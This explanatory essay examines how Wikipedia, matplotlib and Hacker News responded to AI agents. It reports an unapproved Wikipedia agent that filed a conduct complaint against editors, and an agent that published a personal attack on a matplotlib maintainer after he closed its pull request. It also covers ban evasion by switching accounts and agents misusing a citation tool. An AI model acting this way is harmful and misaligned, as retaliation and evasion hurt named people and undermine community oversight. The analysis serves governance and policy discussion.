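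The first group was right that Wikipedia had the authority to act. The policy's definition of a bot doesn't depend on speed, so Lebleu could block TomWikiAssist under the existing policy once it had admitted to being an agent. The second group was right that editors might never notice an agent that didn't admit to being one. They watch for speed and volume because a faulty script can damage thousands of pages before anyone stops it.

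An agent that makes one edit every ten minutes works at 1/200 of the usual speed limit for bots. Its six edits in an hour would not be unusual for a keen volunteer, but it would make 144 edits a day. The agent in this case described itself as "editing at scale", but The Wikipedian found that it had kept to a human pace and volume.

Patrollers caught TomWikiAssist by its prose, which is a less reliable clue than speed. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing cites research in which heavy users of language models identified AI-generated articles correctly about 90% of the time. If one new page in ten comes from AI and an expert is right 90% of the time about both kinds, half the pages the expert tags as AI-generated will be human-written. The guide's estimate that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake is therefore too optimistic if most pages are human-written. Suspicious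 members of r/changemyview would have accused so many innocent people for the same reason.

### Whether civility rules protect an agent

Wikipedia's civility rule exists so that people who argue about an article will still be willing to work together. Wikipedia depends on volunteers, and insults drive them away. An insult may affect what a language model writes next, but it doesn't make the model stop contributing. If models turn out to have feelings that people can hurt, that would be a reason to treat them decently, but it isn't the reason for this rule, and it wouldn't give an agent permission to edit.

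Human editors have better reasons to object to "clanker". Patrollers sometimes suspect the wrong account, and a newcomer called a clanker for stiff prose may well leave. People who read the exchange also learn what language the community accepts.

Some editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was an agent at all. One argued that the question didn't matter, because editors would proceed in the same way against a person pretending to be an agent. That is true of the block, but the question matters for the insult, which would have been directed at a person if the doubters were right. Editors can therefore have good reason to discourage the word even if the agent has no claim to protection from it.

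The harassment rule protects people from others who try to frighten them or wear them down until they stop editing. Switching off an unapproved bot is different. The bot policy even encourages operators to give other editors a way to disable a bot without blocking it, which TomWikiAssist seems to have lacked.

The agent's complaint does include a more reasonable concern, that individual editors tried to stop an account by means outside the blocking procedure. If they had been wrong about the account, they would have had no agreed process for correcting the mistake. Any human editor could raise this objection without accepting that anyone had harassed the agent.

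The personal-attack charge at least concerned a real person. But the rule against personal attacks is meant to stop editors from abusing one another instead of discussing the work, and asking who runs a bot isn't abuse when the bot policy requires operators to identify themselves. *The Interrogation* complains that editors asked about the agent and barely mentioned its edits. That would be a fair complaint if the agent were a human editor, but it was an unapproved bot, and the main problem was its missing operator.

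The agent could have made a better argument from the same policy. The policy treats a bot as an alternative account of its operator, subject to every Wikipedia policy like any other account. On that reading, an insult to TomWikiAssist was an insult to Jacobs, whom the civility rules do protect. But Jacobs would then have had to make the complaint himself, because operators aren't supposed to use a bot's account to reply to messages about the bot. He would also have had to take responsibility for everything the agent had written.

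This seems the right way to apply the rules. They protect the operator like any other editor, and they protect people mistaken for software, but they don't give the software its own right to file a complaint. If they did, an operator could stay hidden while the agent produced complaints in seconds, each of which a volunteer would have to read.

### The problem of naming the operator

Wikipedia also forbids outing, which means revealing another editor's real name or other personal details unless that editor has already disclosed them on the site. Many contributors use pseudonyms, some because they write about people or governments that might retaliate.

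After TomWikiAssist gave Jacobs's full name, editors couldn't be sure whether they were allowed to use it. If the agent counted as his alternative account, he had in effect disclosed his own name, but if it counted as separate from him, it had outed him, and repeating the name would expose him further. The name might also have been false, in which case they would have been investigating a stranger. Jacobs later spoke to 404 Media as the agent's operator, but the editors on the talk page couldn't have known he would.

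The bot policy avoids most of this difficulty because it asks for the operator's Wikipedia account, which can be pseudonymous. An experienced editor with a pseudonym can answer questions and repair damage, and has an established account to lose. Editors were therefore entitled to ask which account was responsible for TomWikiAssist. The request for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts went further. It may have been meant to check whether the name was genuine, but it also invited the agent to post more of a private person's details on a public page. Emailing the account was a better way to check.

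### What the operator said

Jacobs told 404 Media that "there was a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia" and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. According to Gizmodo's summary of the interview, he called the ban an "overreaction". He also objected to the attempts to stop the agent and find out who ran it. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that he later told Nieman Lab the editors seemed "quite disoriented and terrified". He thought the community was refusing to face up to new tools.

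He had a point about the gaps in Wikipedia's coverage, which any editor can help fill. But he could have asked the agent for drafts, checked them and proposed changes under his own name. He would then have done some of the work that he left to patrollers.

Jacobs also said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. If he did, the agent's blog posts are poor evidence that an agent will start a public campaign on its own after a community rejects it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, which brought the story to the public, described the posts as "angry", but much of their text is milder. In *Being Flagged* the agent accepts the warning, and in *The Interrogation* it accepts the block.

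Jacobs may have been following the dispute as it happened. The Wikipedian reports that one editor searched the public history of the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two attempts to halt the agent. Someone who was maintaining the software that week could have answered the editors or shut the agent down. The agent may have made the change itself through an account belonging to Jacobs, but he would still have been responsible for supervising it.

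It is unclear whether Jacobs asked for the conduct complaint or the agent wrote it with only its general instructions. The second case would give researchers some evidence of how agents behave when people obstruct them, but it would make little difference to Wikipedia, whose policy holds the operator responsible either way.

### The ban on AI-written article text

Editors had been tightening their rules on AI for months. Since August 2025 they had been able to delete obviously AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. The November 2025 guideline covered only new articles written from scratch, but TomWikiAssist had both written new articles and added to existing ones.

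On 20 March 2026 editors adopted a broader rule. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. The first originally allowed a model to suggest refinements to an editor's own writing, but by 27 March editors had narrowed it to "basic copyedits", the wording quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The second lets editors use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, under a separate guideline.

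The guideline also protects people whose natural style resembles a model's. Editors need more evidence than style before they impose sanctions, and should look at whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies. The precaution is sensible given how often experts misjudge pages, but it also helps an undisclosed agent that cites its sources correctly, since style may be the only sign that it is an agent.

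Beutler Ink reports the vote as 40–2, while others report 44–2. Both figures fit Reporters' Lab's description of overwhelming support among more than 40 editors.

According to Beutler Ink, TomWikiAssist did not cause the ban, although the timing made it look that way. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed" by administrative reports about language models. Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, said the community had earlier been divided. Agents were part of the worry that had grown by March, when, in Lebleu's words, "the mood was shifting, with holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry" (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*).

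Some editors praised the new rule for being simple, but David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Reporters' Lab that it wasn't strict enough. The rule is incomplete for agents because it governs only the text of articles. An agent that only corrected formatting or argued on talk pages would not break it. TomWikiAssist's conduct complaint wouldn't have broken it either, so editors still depend on the bot policy in such cases.

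### HermeneuticMind and the months after

On 19 March, the day before the ban, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. The Wikipedian says the account was making AI-generated edits across a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections and make it harder to link accounts in a sockpuppet investigation. The account became inactive, and an administrator blocked it.

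HermeneuticMind never admitted to being an agent, so it may have been a person pasting in a model's output. It took up far less talk-page space than TomWikiAssist, which answered questions and disclosed what it was. An operator who compared the two cases might decide that disclosure isn't worth the trouble. But HermeneuticMind was harder for editors to deal with, because they had nobody to ask about its earlier edits or any other accounts.

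In June 2026, Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales suggested a more limited role for agents. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he said that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough". But he thought agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, leaving a person to decide what went into an article. This was his own view, since volunteers make the site's editorial rules.

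Newer technical checks do little about agents. In September 2026, the English Wikipedia turned on a tool that warns editors when they paste in text carrying a chatbot's hidden data. An agent that submits its edits through software doesn't paste anything into the editing window, so it doesn't trigger the warning.

In October the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, was still applying its existing bot rules to agents. It had investigated activity on its sites that it attributed to agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that these agents had made some edits that never went live and, in others, had tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from elsewhere. Wikipedia allows bots that operators disclose and the community approves, but these agents were neither disclosed nor approved.

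*Wikimedia Detected Activity From OpenAI’s ‘Rogue’ Agents Across Its Platforms* (Gil, 2026) reports that the foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. The foundation said that heavy traffic from the agents may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its data services, and that such incidents were difficult to investigate. Editors had learned the name of TomWikiAssist's operator from the agent itself within days, but the foundation had to work out who was responsible for these agents from traces on its own systems, months after some of the activity.

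## Matplotlib: an agent that attacked a maintainer's reputation

TomWikiAssist made its accusations on a Wikipedia talk page, so an administrator could stop them by revoking its access. A month earlier, in February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun had submitted code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh had rejected it. Within about two hours of submitting the code, the agent had attacked Shambaugh by name in a long post of accusations on its own website, where nobody at matplotlib could remove it.

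### The code request and the attack

Matplotlib is open-source software, so anyone can read its code and propose changes. Contributors propose a change by opening a pull request on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. A maintainer reviews the request and either merges it into the library or closes it.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes a surge of poor contributions written with AI coding tools. Matplotlib had responded by requiring new code to involve a person who could show that they understood the change. At first, people were pasting in a model's output. Then agents began to submit code by themselves, especially after the release of OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on a personal computer.

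MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw and used a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, which was less than two weeks old according to Longterm Wiki, which dates its creation to 31 January. The agent picked up a task posted by matplotlib's maintainers to replace one function for combining arrays of numbers with a faster equivalent. The existing function is slow because it interleaves the arrays' elements in memory. The replacement copies each array as a block, then swaps rows and columns without moving the data. The two functions are safely interchangeable only if the arrays have matching dimensions, and the agent found three places in the code where they did. *Two Hours of War*, the agent's own log of the episode, reports that the change cut running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36% (Rathbun, 2026).

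Shambaugh closed the request with a comment that the task was for human contributors. The agent then searched his record on the project and found at least seven of his speed improvements that matplotlib had merged. It cited them in a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", where it called him a hypocrite. It claimed that seeing an AI do this work had made him doubt his own value, and that he had lashed out to protect "his little fiefdom". It also brought up his personal blog and hobby projects. Shambaugh said the post presented invented details as fact.

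The agent linked to the post in a comment on the closed request and told him to "judge the code, not the coder". Its log covers this stage under the heading "Counterattack", and the log's list of lessons includes "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

Shambaugh replied politely and at some length on the request page. He wrote that a public post accusing a maintainer of prejudice was an inappropriate response to a closed request, and that a contributor who disagreed should first ask for an explanation. Personal attacks would normally have led to an immediate ban, but he held off to see how an unprecedented situation would develop. He also wrote that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct.

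The agent published an apology within about a day but left the original attack online. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the agent still appeared to be "running riot" across other open-source projects.

### Newcomer tasks as an investment

Matplotlib's maintainers had labelled the task a "good first issue", reserving it for people new to the project. Shambaugh had found the speed-up, worked out the solution and run the benchmarks himself. He wrote that preparing the task took him longer than making the change would have. The task was meant to give an inexperienced programmer a low-risk way to learn and a real improvement to be proud of.

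This only makes sense if some of the newcomers stay. Suppose that preparing a task and coaching someone through it takes a maintainer three hours more than making the change alone. If one newcomer in twenty stays and later does a hundred hours of useful work, each task yields five hours of work on average, which is more than the three extra hours the maintainer spent. If an agent takes the task, the project gets only the change, which the maintainer could have made sooner, and the newcomer who might have learned from it has to look for another task.

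A few months earlier, khim (2025) had made the same point in *Generative AI for PRs*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN. Replying to someone who had compared a coding model to a diligent intern, khim wrote that people spend time on an intern in the hope of getting a good colleague, and that it was hard to see how time spent on a language model could be worthwhile.

Coaching an agent that saves its notes can do some good, but matplotlib would benefit only if the operator kept the agent running and working on matplotlib. MJ Rathbun's log includes a technical lesson about how the two functions handle memory, but the four general lessons at the end are all about fighting gatekeepers.

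### Judging the code without the coder

The agent argued that a function's speed doesn't depend on who wrote it, and that a project hurts its own users when it rejects working code because of its author. Matplotlib had merged a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but closed the agent's 36% speed-up without reviewing it. The agent concluded that the only relevant difference was who had submitted the code.

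That was accurate. Shambaugh had closed the request because of who sent it, and some people thought he was wrong to. In *Misaligned PRs*, a blog post by a writer who follows WordPress, Matt said he would probably have accepted the code, though he wondered whether a contributor can license work that an AI created and nobody can copyright.

The maintainers replied that speed was only one of their goals. Another maintainer explained on the request page why they reserved some tasks for newcomers, and Shambaugh added that they also had to consider the burden of review, trust and the health of the community. The newcomer argument covers only the reserved tasks, so it can't justify keeping agents out of the whole project. The stronger reason for the general rule is that somebody has to understand a change, answer questions about it and help if it breaks something later. Maintainers can ask that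 of a person, but they didn't know who was behind crabby-rathbun.

The agent's comparison of percentages was also weak. The two figures measured changes to different pieces of code, and neither showed how much time users would save or how likely the change was to cause trouble. In later discussion, the maintainers decided that the improvement depended too much on the particular machine and was too fragile to be worth making, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone.

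A commenter on Shambaugh's blog objected that a human newcomer would then have wasted their time too, and that rejecting the code for its performance would have avoided the dispute. Another replied that a human would at least have learned something from the feedback. The objection is partly right, because the maintainers judged the code's technical merits only after closing the request, so they couldn't have closed it on those grounds. But maintainers would have to review all agent-written code to reject it on technical grounds, and the rule exists to spare them that work.

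The post's least plausible claim is that Shambaugh was insecure. He had found the improvement himself and offered it to strangers. Someone anxious to keep such work for himself would have made the change and taken the credit.

### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data away from it. The operator switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

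The agent had standing instructions to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests. It also set its own reminders to check for replies. The operator told it to blog often so the operator could follow its work without getting messages from it. Most of the operator's messages were a few words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

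The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the clauses around it are denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent then kept running for days.

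The statement included the agent's personality file. OpenClaw gives each agent a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session and is allowed to edit. This one described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions. It included the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you," along with instructions not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information.

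Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. He saw none of the elaborate tricks people often use to get past a model's safety training. Still, an operator who tells an agent to push back and not to ask before replying removes the most obvious chance to stop a post like this one.

### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh considered three explanations and put odds on each:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he gave for it |
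|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | Activity day and night, very fast research, the operator's denial, the agent's apology |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator, no private logs, six days of silence |
| A human pretended to be an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind, and people posing as agents elsewhere |

Using GitHub's public records, Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals for a continuous 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into this run. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) dates the code request to Monday 9 February, but according to both the agent's log and Shambaugh's data, it came during the run.

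Nobody types at regular intervals for 59 hours, so the data is good evidence that software was running the account. It is much weaker evidence that the operator didn't intervene, because the operator could have sent an instruction to retaliate in a few seconds without leaving a trace on GitHub. The speed of the research and the machine-like prose also make a human impostor unlikely, but an agent acting on orders would have produced them too.

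The evidence that the operator gave no such order is weaker. The operator denied giving one, but had an obvious reason to. The agent also wrote that its operator's guidance came only after the attack, though in the same comment it seemed to say that it had deployed itself. The personality file in the operator's statement matched one the agent had posted, apart from a few missing lines, but the operator could have controlled both. Perhaps the best evidence is that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be surprising if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. Shambaugh's 75% is a reasonable guess, though nobody could check it without the operator's private logs.

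Shambaugh also left open where the agent's combativeness came from. Spelling mistakes in the personality file suggest that a person wrote some lines. Other lines read as if a model wrote them, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" was added. Shambaugh thought it most likely that the operator wrote part of the file and the agent added to it.

### The sceptics' case

Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but added that it was also "trivial to prompt your bot into doing these kinds of things". A commenter on Shambaugh's blog found the post too different in tone from the agent's other writing. She suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally, and hid behind the character while prompting the agent to retaliate.

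Shambaugh had noted that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post through their websites. Another commenter replied that anyone who wanted one would ask for an emotional response to discrimination, without calling it a "hit piece," and that a model might well write that.

Later descriptions of the case don't settle the matter. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, uses "Allegedly" in its headline. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on why it can be hard to hold anyone responsible for an AI system, calls the attack autonomous, but its source is Shambaugh's own account.

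Shambaugh argued that whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent acted alone matters less than people think, because either way someone can now produce a personal attack with little effort and stay hidden. That is true for the target and for matplotlib, which would hold the operator responsible in both cases. The difference matters much more for prevention. If the operator ordered the attack, this is the old problem of a person harassing someone under a false name, with better tools. If the agent acted alone, operators who mean no harm can also cause such attacks, so they need to review what their agents publish about people.

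One case can't show how often either happens. Manita and Amari caution that direct evidence about autonomous agents in open source comes mostly from this account. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking publicly whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, and he linked to Shambaugh's post as his example (Matias 2026).

### Why the maintainer had more to lose

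Shambaugh works on matplotlib under his own name, and a record of good contributions can help a programmer's career. That openness also let the agent search everything he had done on the project for material to use against him, and anyone who looked him up afterwards could find what it wrote. He worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot to review his job application and be told that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

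The agent's name mattered very little by comparison. A reader noticed that it resembled that of Mary Jane Rathbun, a crustacean zoologist who died in 1943, and crustaceans are a running joke among OpenClaw users. The operator could drop the name and start again with another. Longterm Wiki reports that the agent suggested a way round the closure: "Close/re-open from a different account." In Friedman and Resnick's model, cheats can escape punishment by changing names freely. Here, that freedom also gave the agent's side an advantage in a public quarrel, because only the maintainer had to keep the same name.

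The post persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimated, from a rough impression, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. His explanation is plausible. The agent produced its accusations in a couple of hours, but checking them would have meant going through the request, the project's rules and years of Shambaugh's contributions.

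The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as reputation working properly. The reporter and the site were publicly identified and had reputations to protect, so readers knew whom to blame and the site had to correct the record. He could not put the same pressure on MJ Rathbun's operator.

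He was also unusually well placed to defend himself. He knew from the start that the author was an agent, not an obsessive stranger who might come to his home. He had already removed much of his personal information from data brokers, and he could spend hours writing his own account. Many volunteers would not have had the time or expertise to do the same.

Moderators have always risked retaliation from people they turn away, and communities usually respond by banning the offender. Matplotlib could ban the agent's account and report it to GitHub, but a ban would not have removed the post. GitHub hosted the agent's website, so GitHub or the agent's operator could have taken the post down. Manita and Amari compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations with several regulatory frameworks and found that none covered an agent publishing attacks on a named person after a rejection.

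Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, because he wanted to preserve the evidence. The agent's activity on GitHub stopped shortly after the operator came forward.

### How projects changed their contribution rules

Matplotlib already had a rule against agents. Manita and Amari quote its contributing guide, which lists "External AI tooling (e.g. bots, agents) directly interacting with the project" among unacceptable uses. The rule covers opening requests and posting comments as well as writing code. The guide also warns that maintainers may ban people who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI, or report them to GitHub.

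LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, had also banned autonomous agents before the incident. It lets people use AI if they read and review everything the model writes before asking anyone else to. They remain the authors and must be able to answer questions during review. LLVM also bars AI from its "good first issue" tasks, for much the same reason that matplotlib's maintainers gave.

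About a day after the matplotlib closure, the same agent submitted code to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and exposed a gap in the project's rules. SymPy's policy, adopted only weeks before, was written for people using AI tools. A member wrote on the project's mailing list that, in the agent's case, "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". SymPy's contributors still rejected the code. Manita, who later co-wrote the comparison of policies, proposed an amendment on agents the next day, but the project closed the proposal without adopting it. The question was still open in May.

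Many other projects wrote rules during 2026. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found 281 AI policies among GitHub's 2,000 most popular projects and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. About 83% of the policies permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions, and 15% forbade it. Two-thirds required substantial human involvement, such as reviewing the code and being able to explain it. Rules on conversation were stricter. Among the policies that covered it, twice as many banned AI-written comments as permitted them.

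Hora and colleagues recorded only 26 explicit bans on autonomous agents among the measures against low-quality AI work, so at most about one policy in eleven banned them. Many of the other policies would still exclude an unsupervised agent because it can't provide the human reviewer they require.

MJ Rathbun did not cause all of this. Of the 92 separate AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 were created in 2026, but maintainers were already struggling with the volume of AI contributions. LLVM cited a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025 as the reason for its policy. The data-transfer project curl ended its paid bug-report programme on 1 February, before the matplotlib incident, after reports reached roughly eight times the normal rate and none of them proved valid.

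Some projects went beyond asking for a human in the loop. Ghostty, a terminal program, began requiring someone to personally vouch for first-time contributors, according to a post in *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the software company Modular's forum. Ghostty also accepts requests only if they are for tasks its maintainers have already approved and were not opened by an agent. Under its policy, people who submit bad AI-generated work risk being added to a public "denouncement list", which blocks their future contributions and which other projects can consult.

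Vouching should work better than denouncing against an agent like MJ Rathbun, because the agent can get around a blocklist by changing its name but would still need a vouch from someone the project trusts. Being on the blocklist does more damage to a person who contributes under their real name, especially if the maintainers were mistaken about who or what wrote the code.

The maintainers of the testing tool Vitest use a gentler method. They label requests that seem to come entirely from an agent "maybe automated", and these close after three days unless a real person responds. An honest contributor whose request is mislabeled only has to reply. The method also makes the refusal less personal, which might have helped Shambaugh, whose name was on the decision the agent objected to. But an agent that answers messages itself could still pass for a real person, and MJ Rathbun was instructed to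 answer them.

A few projects stopped taking code from strangers. The drawing tool tldraw closed to outside contributions, and PocketBase, which makes software for storing an application's data, temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators because of what it called "LLM spam". Outsiders can still open a discussion in PocketBase and link to their own copy of the code. These limits reduce maintainers' work, but they also remove the easy first task that matplotlib was trying to protect. Vouching makes it harder for newcomers to start too, though less so, because those who don't know anyone in a project have to find a sponsor before they can show what they can do.

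## Hacker News: a ban on generated comments beside a rule against accusations

Scott Shambaugh knew from the start that an AI agent was attacking him, but members of the technology forum Hacker News usually have only a comment's text to judge whether a machine wrote it. Since March 2026, the forum's guidelines have banned comments that a language model wrote or edited. Under an older rule, members should not accuse one another of being fake. Together, the two rules mean that a member who suspects a comment came from a machine should help get it removed, preferably without voicing the suspicion in the thread.

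### Why the site forbids accusations

Hacker News' *Guidelines* tell members to assume good faith and to answer the strongest plausible reading of what someone wrote. They also ban insinuations of shilling, astroturfing, "brigading, foreign agents, and the like". Brigading is when a group joins a thread together to sway it.

A moderator who posts as dang defended this rule at length in 2023. He wrote that most such accusations turn out to be unsupported as soon as he investigates them, and he blamed what he called the "shill threshold". The further someone's opinion is from your own, the harder it is to believe that they mean it, and past some point you decide that somebody must be paying them. Each reader has a different threshold, so members who agree that the site is full of obvious shills can't agree on who the shills are. On a large forum someone is always past someone else's threshold,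 so accusations would fill the threads even if nobody were manipulating anything.

An accusation takes one sentence to write, and the accused can hardly prove their sincerity. People who feel wrongly accused feel entitled to hit back harder, so the thread turns into a fight. According to dang, accusations backfire even against someone who really is repeating propaganda, because that person digs in and undecided readers side with them against the accuser.

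He estimated that well over 99% of these comments come from bias, with no real abuse behind them. He based that figure on his experience, and acknowledged that finding no trace of abuse doesn't prove an accusation false, since a clever enough manipulator would leave none. Even so, a moderator who can check voting records can judge much better than a reader who dislikes a comment.

Most of this defence applies to accusations of being an AI. Such accusations derail threads too, and an agent can escalate a quarrel as well as a person can, as matplotlib's maintainers found. The shill threshold fits less well, because people mostly suspect shilling from the opinion expressed, whereas a suspicion of AI can start from the writing, which may contain evidence.

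### From an unwritten rule to a guideline

The moderators had opposed machine-written comments for years. In 2023 dang wrote that "bots have never been allowed" and asked members to flag AI-generated comments. He repeated this around August 2025, making an exception for the account that posts the site's regular hiring threads. But he was reluctant to add the ban to the guidelines because he thought that they arguably implied it already, that the technology was changing quickly, and that members were handling the problem well enough.

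That December a member, embedding-shape, asked for a written rule on replies that paste in a chatbot's answer, in a thread titled *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden*. Another member, tptacek, defended the unwritten approach. He called the site "a common law system", in which the guidelines resemble a constitution and the moderators' comments serve as precedents. He argued that if the guidelines grew too long, nobody would read them, and members would argue over the wording of each new rule. He also complained that people were randomly accusing others of using language models, even when spelling mistakes showed that a person had written the comment.

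embedding-shape objected that newcomers could learn of an unwritten rule only by breaking it or watching someone else break it. This matters for agents too. An operator who wanted to behave well would probably read the guidelines page before setting up an agent, but not several years of moderators' comments.

In March 2026, moderators banned both generated and AI-edited comments on the grounds that "HN is for conversation between humans". The moderator dang explained that he had included editing to protect people who use ChatGPT to fix their grammar without realising how badly readers will react. He had seen many of them get flamed, and he worried especially about members who were nervous about their English.

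Part of the AI rule therefore exists because of the accusers. Discouraging nervous writers from using an AI tool is probably easier than stopping thousands of readers from sneering at the result. But this makes the people likely to be attacked responsible for preventing it, and it gives their attackers a rule to cite. dang said that moderators would have to apply this part of the rule cautiously.

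### Keeping machine text out without naming it

The guidelines don't say whether "this is AI" counts as an insinuation, though the phrase "and the like" could cover it. r/changemyview's rule against accusations of bad faith seems to have covered such remarks. On Hacker News, dang said in early 2025 that members could downvote or flag comments they thought were generated, but that "calling out" was "more of a grey area" because accusers could be wrong in so many ways. He had just mistaken a generated comment for a human one, and said he wasn't sure how to make the rule precise.

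Members still accuse each other of posting AI-written comments. In July 2026, under a comment by dang about AI text, one member wrote a friendly reply to someone who disagreed with him, then said he had wasted his time on "a clearly ai-written comment". The accused member denied it, and neither could prove their claim. Their exchange about how to review other people's work had become an argument about whether AI wrote the comment.

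Flagging avoids this. According to Hacker News' *FAQ*, members need a small amount of karma, roughly their upvotes minus their downvotes, to flag a comment. Flags can kill a comment, which hides it from everyone who hasn't chosen to see dead posts. If enough other members vouch for a dead comment, the site restores it. Moderators also sometimes cancel unfair flags.

The guidelines ask members not to announce that they have flagged a comment. This keeps the thread on its subject and may also make the flags more reliable. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* points out that the wisdom of crowds depends on independent judgements, which people may not make when they can read each other's comments. A member who sees three replies calling a comment AI-generated is less likely to judge it independently.

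Members can also email the moderators, who can look at private data such as voting histories and site access patterns. That data could expose an agent that posts at regular intervals day and night, as MJ Rathbun did on GitHub. It would be much less useful for detecting a person who pastes in a model's text, because that person's visits look like anyone else's. In 2023, dang said that moderators could still often recognise AI use when an account did it repeatedly.

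In mid-2026 dang told a member whose posts had been "classified as genai" that nobody could know for sure whether they were. The moderators used imperfect measures because AI text was inundating the site and members felt strongly about it. In most of the similar cases he had traced, the member had used something like a grammar checker and hadn't thought of it as AI editing. Those cases probably don't represent all the AI text on the site, since spammers have little reason to discuss their writing tools with a moderator.

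An honest member can answer a public accusation, but may not know why their comment disappeared if others flagged it silently. In July 2026, dang said the site would probably start asking members why they had flagged a post, with suspected AI as one of the choices. That would help authors only if someone told them the reason. He was less keen on a visible marker, such as the automatic labels on the EA Forum, because Hacker News has always resisted tags.

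### The case against the ban

usefulposter's *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments*, the thread where members discussed the new guideline, drew 1,582 comments in about a day. Many objected to it. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* sets out their main argument, that readers should judge a comment by its content, and that dismissing a good point because of where it came from is a fallacy. Nobody objects when a member uses a thesaurus or asks a friend to proofread, so a ban on AI editing draws an arbitrary line. The site also already had rules against shallow comments, whoever or whatever wrote them.

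The objection is most persuasive from people who need the help. One member, who had dyslexia and spoke English as a second language, wrote that readers had downvoted an earlier account for its grammar, and asked whether the rule now barred them from checking their grammar with a language model. Another member, replying to dang's explanation, argued that readers notice clumsy AI editing but not light corrections that preserve the writer's voice, so they judge the practice by its worst examples.

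dang's answer, from July 2025, was that non-native speakers nearly always do fine and that the site is better off with what they originally wrote. dang also said that the greatest threat to the site was a lack of new users, and that hostility to newcomers did more harm than enforcing conventions did good. In the March thread, a member linked to a case where readers had preferred a non-native speaker's own version to the polished one. Another replied, "I don't believe a single one of those people." It is easy to praise rough English when someone asks for a comparison, and the dyslexic member's downvotes suggest that readers are less generous at other times.

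Readers can judge a self-contained argument well by its content, but in a conversation they also want to question the person who made it. One member who reviews many AI-written documents at work told dang in a reply that when he finds a gap in one, he can't tell whether the author misunderstood the subject or missed a mistake by the model. He also can't find out where a surprising idea came from.

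This is a good reason to ban generated comments, but a much weaker one to ban edited comments. Someone who asked a model to correct their grammar can still explain and defend what they meant. The better argument for banning edited comments too is that moderators would otherwise have to settle repeated disputes over whether someone used AI only to edit. A university teacher in the March thread described a similar problem with students who insist that they used AI only to translate their own work.

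### How often an accusation would be right

The odds change as AI comments become more common. For example, a test run on 10,000 comments might catch 90% of the AI ones and wrongly flag 2% of the human ones.

| Share of comments from AI | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

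If 1% of comments were AI-generated, a member who trusted the test would falsely accuse about two people for every AI comment caught. At 50%, they would catch 45 AI comments for every person falsely accused. The case for a norm against accusations therefore weakens as agents become common, because it can no longer rely on accusations usually being mistaken.

Other parts of the case still hold. In every row, each human comment has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged. If the errors fell at random, someone who posted 100 comments would have an 87% chance of at least one wrong flag. Derailment gets worse, because members who announced every positive result in the last row would post 4,600 accusations.

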